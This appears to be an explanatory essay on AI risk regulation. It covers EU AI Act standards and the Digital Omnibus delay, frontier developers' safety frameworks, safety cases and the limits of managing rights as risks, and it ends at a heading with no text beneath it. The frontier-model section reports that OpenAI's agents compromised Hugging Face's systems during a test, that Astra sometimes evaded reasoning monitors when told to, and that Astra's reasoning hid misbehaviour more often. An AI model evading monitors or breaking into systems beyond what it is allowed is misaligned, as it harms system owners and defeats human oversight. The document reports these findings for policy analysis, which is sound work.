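Providers that must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy need to know what inspectors will consider appropriate. Harmonised standards are meant to specify this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, so public authorities must prove that the system does not comply.

Suppose an inspector thinks the screening tool gives recruiters too little control. Without a standard, the company has to argue from the general wording of Article 14 that its design is good enough. If it has followed a harmonised standard on human oversight, it can show the inspector its test results, and she has to explain why the tool still breaks the law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically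 deemed compliant". That is slightly too strong, because authorities can rebut the presumption of compliance.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may meet the requirements in some other way, but it must then explain how. Most companies are likely to follow the standards, which gives the people who write them a great deal of influence.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A joint committee of the two bodies, set up in 2021, drafts them. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not write the text. When a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only once the standard is cited. Member states can also object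 to a standard that does not meet the law's requirements, under the 2008 framework on EUR-Lex.

In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system that Article 17 mandates. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

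ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up an AI management system, but its goals and definitions differ from the Act's, so the Commission wanted a new standard. The October 2025 draft of that standard, EN 18286, treats quality as compliance with all the duties the Act places on providers, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 a company works towards objectives it has largely chosen itself. A company already certified under ISO/IEC 42001 would not have to start again, because an annex to the draft matches the clauses of the two standards.

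The draft covers a provider's work throughout the life of a system, with clauses on identifying the relevant laws, training staff, controlling design, managing data, dealing with suppliers, handling changes and reporting serious incidents. An annex gives guidance on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. The software company might use it to consult applicants' groups about the tool before launch, but the annex is informative, meaning that following it is optional.

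EN 18286 covers the company's procedures and creates no presumption that the tool itself meets Articles 9 to 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore exaggerates considerably when it says "This standard changes everything". A company could follow EN 18286 closely and still not know how accurate its tool has to be, how representative its data must be or how much risk it may accept. The other standards cover those questions, but most are unfinished.

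It is also legally unsettled whether following the standard creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. Article 40 of the Act attaches that presumption to the requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's request for standards mentions Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for both groups of duties, and the Commission has cited the standard, so authorities will probably accept it as evidence of compliance with Article 17. But the EU's courts have not ruled on the point.

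### The draft standard on risk management

The standard most relevant to applicants is prEN 18228, a draft on risk management. The May 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is not intended for managing risks to organisations. This addresses the JRC's main complaint about the international standards. A provider that followed the draft could not rank a two-day outage above 300 lost interviews merely because the outage costs more.

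The process resembles the one in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Managers first adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The team uses this policy to set criteria, writes a plan and opens a file to record every later step. It then works out how each hazard could harm someone.

For the screening tool, the hazard might be training data with very few successful applicants who had taken career breaks. In one risk scenario, an employer uses the tool for a job that attracts many parents returning to work. The hazardous situation arises when the tool gives a qualified mother a low score and the recruiter never reaches her name. The harm is that she loses a fair chance of the job. Separating these steps shows the team where it could intervene. It could improve the data, warn employers about using the tool for such jobs, or make the tool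 add some lower-ranked CVs to the recruiter's list.

The team then estimates, evaluates and reduces the risk in the usual cycle, and checks that its measures have not created new risks.

The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 has nearly the same sentence. Suppose one company decides its hiring tool may wrongly reject 1 per cent of qualified applicants, and a competitor allows 5 per cent. Among 10,000 qualified applicants, the first tool could wrongly reject 100 and the second 500, yet both companies might follow the standard. The draft limits this freedom somewhat, because providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most tools achieve 1 per cent, the competitor will find 5 per cent hard to defend. Decades of clinical evidence and specialised standards help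 to establish what is normal for medical devices, but hiring tools have little of either.

The main process covers fundamental rights, and a separate annex discusses how to set criteria for interferences with them. That annex is also informative (non-binding), so the standard offers guidance but no firm rule for its most difficult judgement.

The draft is well behind schedule. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*, the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, was due by February 2025 but began on 7 May 2026. The entry lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If the risk standard takes as long, providers could rely on it from early July 2027, five months before the rules for hiring tools begin. The Commission may need longer to review it because it deals with fundamental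 rights. The draft also depends on an unfinished document on logging, transparency and human oversight, so a delay to one could hold up the other.

### The Digital Omnibus

The rules for hiring tools were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. By late 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines for the standards, and they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, such as letting some drafts skip a final vote. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules until standards or other support were available, with a final date after which the rules would apply regardless. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for.

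The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Parliament reports that 423 of its members voted for the regulation, 57 voted against and 174 abstained.

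The Omnibus delayed the rules for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also eased some duties for small and medium-sized companies, and extended some of these concessions to slightly larger ones. For example, both groups may use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

### Was the delay justified?

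The legislators argued for a delay because the standards, other guidance and many national authorities were not ready, and they feared that starting anyway would significantly increase companies' costs. Without standards, the software company would have had to guess what the requirements meant, build its tool accordingly, and perhaps rebuild it when the standards arrived. A large company can afford to rebuild more easily than a start-up can. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the same requirements differently, and a country with no authority could not have enforced them.

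The 16-month postponement hurts the people the Act is supposed to protect. An employer that receives 50,000 applications a year will process about 67,000 in that time, with no duty under the Act to check its hiring tool for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the postponement and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Standards are voluntary, so the Act could have applied without them, as the EU's data protection law did in 2018. The Commission also had the power to write its own "common specifications" when standards were late.

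Another objection is that the Act will cover a high-risk system launched before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus, one sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later copies with the same design. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and possibly to avoid major improvements. Replacing the model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change, but fixing how it reads two-column CVs probably would not. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to use it.

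The case for delay is strongest for requirements that need an agreed measure, such as accuracy, and for biometric systems, whose providers would have had to queue for a small number of notified bodies. It is much weaker for duties that companies could carry out without a standard, such as keeping logs, recording where their data came from or telling employers about known faults. Legislators could have started those duties in 2026 and postponed the rest. Postponing everything made the timetable simpler but made applicants wait longer for protections that companies could already have provided.

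### What already applies

The Act has been coming into force in stages since 2025 and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans; the duty to develop staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on authorities and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI or seeing certain artificial content |
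| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output by systems sold before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The software company therefore has some duties now, even though its screening tool does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. It can't add a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews, because the Commission reads the ban on emotion recognition at work as including recruitment. If it offers applicants a chatbot, it must make sure they know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. It must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus softened this duty by removing the reference to a "sufficient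 level". A woman whom the tool rejects in the meantime can still rely on data protection and discrimination law.

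## How is risk managed for the most capable models?

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is for, but people use general-purpose models for almost anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, can score CVs, draft contracts and find security flaws in a web browser, and OpenAI can't list every use in advance. Developers of frontier models have therefore built their own way of managing risk, which starts from what a model can do and concentrates on a few very severe harms.

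### Where ordinary risk management runs into trouble

Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address systems built for a narrow task. A team could describe the CV-screening tool's purpose, users and likely misuse on a single page. This is harder for a general-purpose model, which has millions of users and whose abilities vary with the instructions and tools they give it. Ziosi and colleagues also find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

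Responsibility is also harder to assign. Suppose the software company rebuilds its screening tool on Astra, and the new version gives lower scores to people who took career breaks. The cause might be OpenAI's training data, the software company's instructions to the model or the employer's settings. OpenAI can't see how the employer hires, and the software company has no access to the training data.

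Developers also have few accidents to learn from. Older industries improved their safety gradually, often after disasters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers can't rely on this approach for harms that may be irreversible or global, such as a pandemic started with AI-designed weapons.

### From threat scenario to release decision

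At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how they will handle the most severe risks. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025. The frameworks differ in detail, but most link capability thresholds to safeguards. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example, and Astra is the first model to reach its highest level, "Critical", for cybersecurity.

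**Threat scenario.** OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each of which could plausibly lead to "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The cyber scenarios in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system.

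OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to existing kinds of attack. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development as well.

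OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, because Astra had solved one task by recalling a different old flaw. The company then built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

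OpenAI's experts also told Astra to break into a browser and an operating system without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. But the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. There was therefore mixed evidence that Astra could defeat "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious rating.

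OpenAI had to guard against criminals using its Astra model and against the model itself attacking someone without permission. OpenAI's agents had already compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that did not involve Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI also added software that blocks dangerous answers, limited the most advanced uses to vetted customers, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work.

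In a test with tempting but forbidden targets, the older model tried to reach them 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model. Senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently".

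OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did delay parts of Astra's development and hold back some large training runs, but it continued smaller-scale work. An outsider can't easily judge whether OpenAI kept its promise.

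Later evidence supports the rating. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described an attack on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows what the model can do, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using it.

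### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries often set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Aviation regulators require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight-hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would suffer a given failure of this kind about once a century.

Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one in ten million flight-hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion flight-hours for each.

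Britain's nuclear regulator sets two levels for the annual risk of an accident that would expose someone outside the site to more than one sievert of radiation, enough to cause serious illness. It expects a plant to stay below 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, and its objective is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting any further protection unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The legal duty continues below the objective, but inspectors seldom press for more.

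Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of a £10 billion accident from 10 in a million to 5 in a million. This reduction in risk is worth about £50,000 a year, or £2 million over 40 years. The operator would probably have to buy the valve if it cost £3 million, but not if it cost £100 million.

Frontier developers describe the harm they want to avoid but not how often they would accept it.

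| Who sets the criterion | Harm | Highest accepted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulators | A failure likely to destroy the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for each type of failure |
| Britain's nuclear regulator | A dose above one sievert to someone off the site | 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, with an objective of 10⁻⁶ |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None stated |
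| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain weapons or cyberattacks | None stated |

### What a capability threshold leaves out

Risk depends on more than a model's abilities. A simple way to estimate yearly cyber risk is to multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The figures in this table are invented.

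| | Before release | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Damage per success | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected damage per year | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |

Model A makes each attack three times as likely to succeed. Model B improves the odds only slightly, but it is cheap and easy to use, so more people attack, and more often. If a developer set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate, only Model A would cross it, although Model B causes four times as much expected damage. Identity checks that turned away 150 of Model B's 200 attackers would reduce its expected damage to $1.5 billion without changing the model.

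If a threshold is only a trigger for closer study, as developers can argue, a model that never crosses it may never receive that study. The argument is a fair description of OpenAI's approach, which also considers whether Astra reduces the cost, time and expertise that an attack requires.

A model can also become more dangerous after its developer has tested it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. Users can give the model more computing time to work on each problem. They can build software around it that divides up the work and supplies tools, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. They can also combine it with something the developer never had, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. Each would raise the chance of success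 in the table without anyone releasing a new model.

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, still want developers to test models before release, but they also recommend other measures, such as monitoring after release and rules for companies that rent out computing power. OpenAI likewise treats its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

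Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already download an equally capable model for free, strict safeguards on a new one may inconvenience honest users while doing little to stop crime. On this reasoning, a developer should compare the world with its model to the world without it.

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's May 2025 policy also allowed weaker safeguards in such a case, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

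However, each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose AI-assisted attacks are expected to cause $500 million in damage a year, and each new model raises the current level by 10 per cent. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small. Yet after twelve releases the total is about $1.6 billion, more than three times the starting level, without any developer breaking a rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses of this kind could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

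A fixed baseline avoids part of the problem. When OpenAI assesses whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so later AI models can't make the help look smaller. But when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, a baseline that changes over time. Only governments, or developers acting together, could cap the total risk, because a single developer doesn't control its competitors.

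### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after 167 people died in the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "Releasing this model to the public does not create an unacceptable risk of a catastrophic cyberattack". More specific claims support it: criminals can't get dangerous help from the model, the model won't attack anyone on its own, and thieves can't steal a copy. Evidence such as test results or an outside security audit supports each of these claims. The case also lists its assumptions, such as that criminals will not find a trick that the testers missed. Readers can see which claims the conclusion depends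 on and challenge the weakest.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that developers use. A developer can show that the model can't do the dangerous thing (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to try (an alignment argument).

Until recently, developers could mostly argue that their models were safe because they weren't capable of serious harm. OpenAI can no longer argue this about Astra's cyber abilities, so it has to argue that its safeguards prevent harm (control) and that the model won't try to cause it (alignment), which are harder to prove. A control argument that depends on reading the model's reasoning is also weaker if the model can keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning.

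Safety cases can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. An AI company that has already announced a launch date might make a similar mistake, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company review its safety case.

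### What twelve companies' frameworks commit them to

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more weight to the important criteria and marked down phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored each framework on governance, another scored it on everything else, and two more then checked all the scores.

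Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The table shows the median in each of the four areas and the score of a hypothetical framework combining the best provision from every company.

| Area | Median | Best provisions combined | A particular weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% | No company commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk |
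| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% | No company says how probable a severe harm may be |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% | Plans to prevent loss of control over a model have a median score of 6% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk is 0% |

The combined framework would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, especially in governance, where other industries have long-established practices. Copying would help less with analysis, because even the best provisions there are weak. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

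The low scores do not show that the companies are careless, because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark and read only the frameworks. A company with good private practices could score badly. A company's practices could also fall short of its framework. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third.

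Several companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic published a third version of its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind added a lower tier of capability levels in April. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, recommends that Anthropic reverse some of its changes. The index describes the new frameworks as fuller but with "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. None of the nine companies it graded received more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers much more than frameworks, so its grades can't show whether the earlier scores have risen.

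### New laws and promises

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but governments have started to build rules on them.

| Instrument | Start date | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; the Commission can fine developers from August 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model; usually use outside evaluators; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
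| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |

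The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Signing the EU's voluntary code is one way to show that they do. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means. Every signatory must consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also requires measurable criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the criteria but has to explain them to the AI Office.

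California's SB 53 imposes its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law does not set a level of acceptable risk. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible. A company can hardly break its word if it says only that it "may consider pausing" rather than promising to "pause development if safeguards fail." Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

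These laws have already led to more disclosure. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document that shows how its practices correspond to California's law and the EU code. It is less certain whether companies' safety practices meet these standards. In December 2025, before the Commission could issue fines, the Future of Life Institute judged that they fell below the code's standard.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the administration and the companies agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December.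 Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies have also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they should check against. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, though the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

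Some outsiders already work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

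An embedded evaluator can check whether a company follows its framework, which Stelling and colleagues could not do from published documents. But the company chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement. Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compared METR's staff, have legal powers that do not depend on the bank's consent.

### Are risk estimates informative or falsely precise?

Some safety researchers want developers to estimate risk in numbers, as the nuclear industry does. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without an explicit limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see or challenge that level. Outsiders would also notice if a published limit rose from one in a million to one in 10,000, but they could miss a change in the meaning of "sufficiently minimize". In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors,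 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for studies of how much AI helps people trying to make biological weapons, and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

Critics reply that the numbers would be guesses. Leveson's doubts about probability estimates apply strongly here, because attackers adapt and there is no long record of similar events. Aviation is also a less helpful precedent than it seems. Regulators accept failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, which engineers can test, but for software they require more rigorous development and checking instead of a failure probability. A frontier model is more like software than like a valve, and the people who might misuse it are even harder to predict.

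Suppose each of the four factors in the invented Model B example could be three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the true expected damage could be anywhere from about $74 million to $486 billion a year. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a more reasonable range is about $700 million to $54 billion. A developer could not honestly use such an estimate to claim that its model stays below a limit of $10 billion.

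The same estimate can still help with comparisons. If identity checks turn away three-quarters of the attackers and those who remain are no more dangerous than those turned away, expected damage falls by three-quarters, whether it started at $700 million or $54 billion. A developer can also see which uncertain factor affects the estimate most and fund a study of it. Developers could start publishing estimates for these purposes now, with their ranges and assumptions. A binding numerical limit should probably wait for better evidence about how often people try to misuse these models and how often they succeed. Incident reports under the new laws may provide some of that evidence.

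## Can violations of rights be managed as risks?

A lack of data is the main obstacle to setting a numerical risk limit for frontier models. Some legal scholars would object to such a limit for a tool that decides who gets a job or a benefit, even if the data were perfect. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge whether the remaining risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. These rights are set out in the EU's Charter and include privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the providers' duty as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

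### The argument against

The argument combines claims from several authors and has four premises:

1. Risk managers rank harms by how probable and how severe they are.
2. They add up harms across a whole population.
3. They accept some remaining harm in return for benefits.
4. A right protects each person from being sacrificed for other people's benefit.

If all four are true, an organisation that manages violations of rights as risks will sometimes accept exactly what those rights forbid.

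Ranking harms requires a way to measure them. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, point out that engineers can observe and measure the dangers of chemicals or machinery, whereas rights are "political constructs" whose limits depend on the circumstances. In 2019, for example, the European Court of Human Rights found that a Spanish supermarket had not violated its cashiers' right to privacy by secretly filming them. The manager suspected theft, the cameras covered an area open to customers, and the filming lasted ten days. No instrument could measure the difference between this and filming in a changing room, which would almost certainly have violated that right.

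Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the main source for this account of what risk managers do, argues that they tend to put harms they can count ahead of harms they can't, so identity theft gets more attention than a loss of dignity. When they add up harms across society, they may dismiss even an immense harm to one person because the collective benefits are large. They have also often set limits for an average person, typically an adult white man, which leaves anyone who differs from him less protected. They usually start by asking how to fix a technology so that people can use it, though sometimes it would be better not to use it.

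The premise about rights is a long-standing moral claim. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in the 1970s that rights are "trumps" over the general welfare, meaning that a government can't override them just because most people would be slightly better off.

Kaminski still thinks risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways, provided that lawmakers correct for its blind spots. Smuha and Yeung are more pessimistic and seriously doubt that anyone can translate fundamental rights into general technical standards with precise measurements.

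### Two designs with the same expected harm

*Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025), a report from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), lists public benefits among the areas where AI can profoundly affect people's rights. Suppose a government agency is choosing between two tools that decide housing benefit claims, and that a million eligible people apply each year. Design A gives every applicant the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful refusal. Design B wrongly refuses 100 members of one ethnic minority and nobody else.

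Design A will wrongly refuse about 100 people (1,000,000 × 1/10,000), the same number as Design B. If each refusal is equally severe, the expected harm is the same, so an analyst who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either design.

Discrimination law treats the two designs differently. The people whom Design A refuses can appeal, but nobody has discriminated against them. If Design B uses ethnicity, or something inseparable from it, the agency is discriminating directly. EU law allows no justification for this in housing benefit, however much money the tool saves. If Design B applies a rule that looks neutral, such as rejecting surnames that a database can't match, the discrimination is indirect. The agency could then try to show that the rule was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. It would probably fail, because refusing eligible people doesn't help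 to detect ineligible ones.

The two designs also differ morally. Under Design A, everyone runs the same tiny risk and benefits from quicker decisions, so most applicants could reasonably prefer it to a slow system. Under Design B, 100 people bear all the harm while everyone else benefits from the quicker decisions.

But a careful risk analyst would also break the total down by group, as is ordinary good practice, and would find the problem. If 50,000 of the applicants belong to the minority, Design B wrongly refuses 1 in 500 of them, 20 times the rate under Design A.

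But it would not fully explain the law. Suppose Design C wrongly refuses 100 of the 50,000 people who applied on an old version of the form. Its rates are identical to Design B's, but it does not discriminate on any ground that the law protects. To tell the two designs apart, the analyst has to know why the tool refused people and which grounds the law protects, and neither fact is a probability.

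A decision based on an accurate estimate of risk can still be unlawful. An exception in EU law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if statistics supported the difference. Young women often paid less for car insurance because, on average, they had fewer serious crashes. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception, although nobody had shown that the statistics were wrong.

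### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations sort each risk into bands for probability and severity and combine the two scores in a risk matrix instead of calculating expected harm. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, multiplies the two scores in its example of a promotion tool.

Suppose the benefits agency scores a fault's probability as 1 if it is below 10 per cent, 2 from 10 to 50 per cent, and 3 above that. It scores severity as 1 if the fault would wrongly refuse fewer than 100 people, 2 for 100 to 1,000, and 3 for more. It has found three possible faults.

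| Fault | Chance this year | Wrongful refusals if it happens | Expected refusals | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date addresses | 9% | 5,000 | 450 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Misread surnames | 11% | 110 | 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Faulty income check | 49% | 990 | 485 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The matrix puts the misread surnames above the out-of-date addresses, although the addresses are expected to cause about 37 times as many refusals. It also gives the surnames and the income check the same score, although the income check is about 40 times worse. The bands cause both mistakes, because they group 11 per cent with 49 per cent but separate it from 9 per cent.

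The scores are also arbitrary. If the agency scored severity as 1, 3 and 9 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the addresses would score 9 and the other two faults 6. The order would reverse even though the facts were the same. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that such errors are most serious when the more likely harms are the milder ones, as they often are, and that a matrix can then rank risks worse than chance would.

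A company can also exploit these weaknesses. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower category. It could estimate probability only from harms it has observed and then collect very little data. If it checks 100 decisions and finds no wrongful refusals, it might report a risk of zero. But a tool that wrongly refuses 3 per cent of applicants, or 30,000 in a million, would still show no wrongful refusals in about one in twenty such checks.

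These faults come from crude methods, and an agency can avoid most of them by using actual estimates with uncertainty ranges. Even a better matrix, however, would not distinguish Design B from Design C.

### Limits that no benefit outweighs

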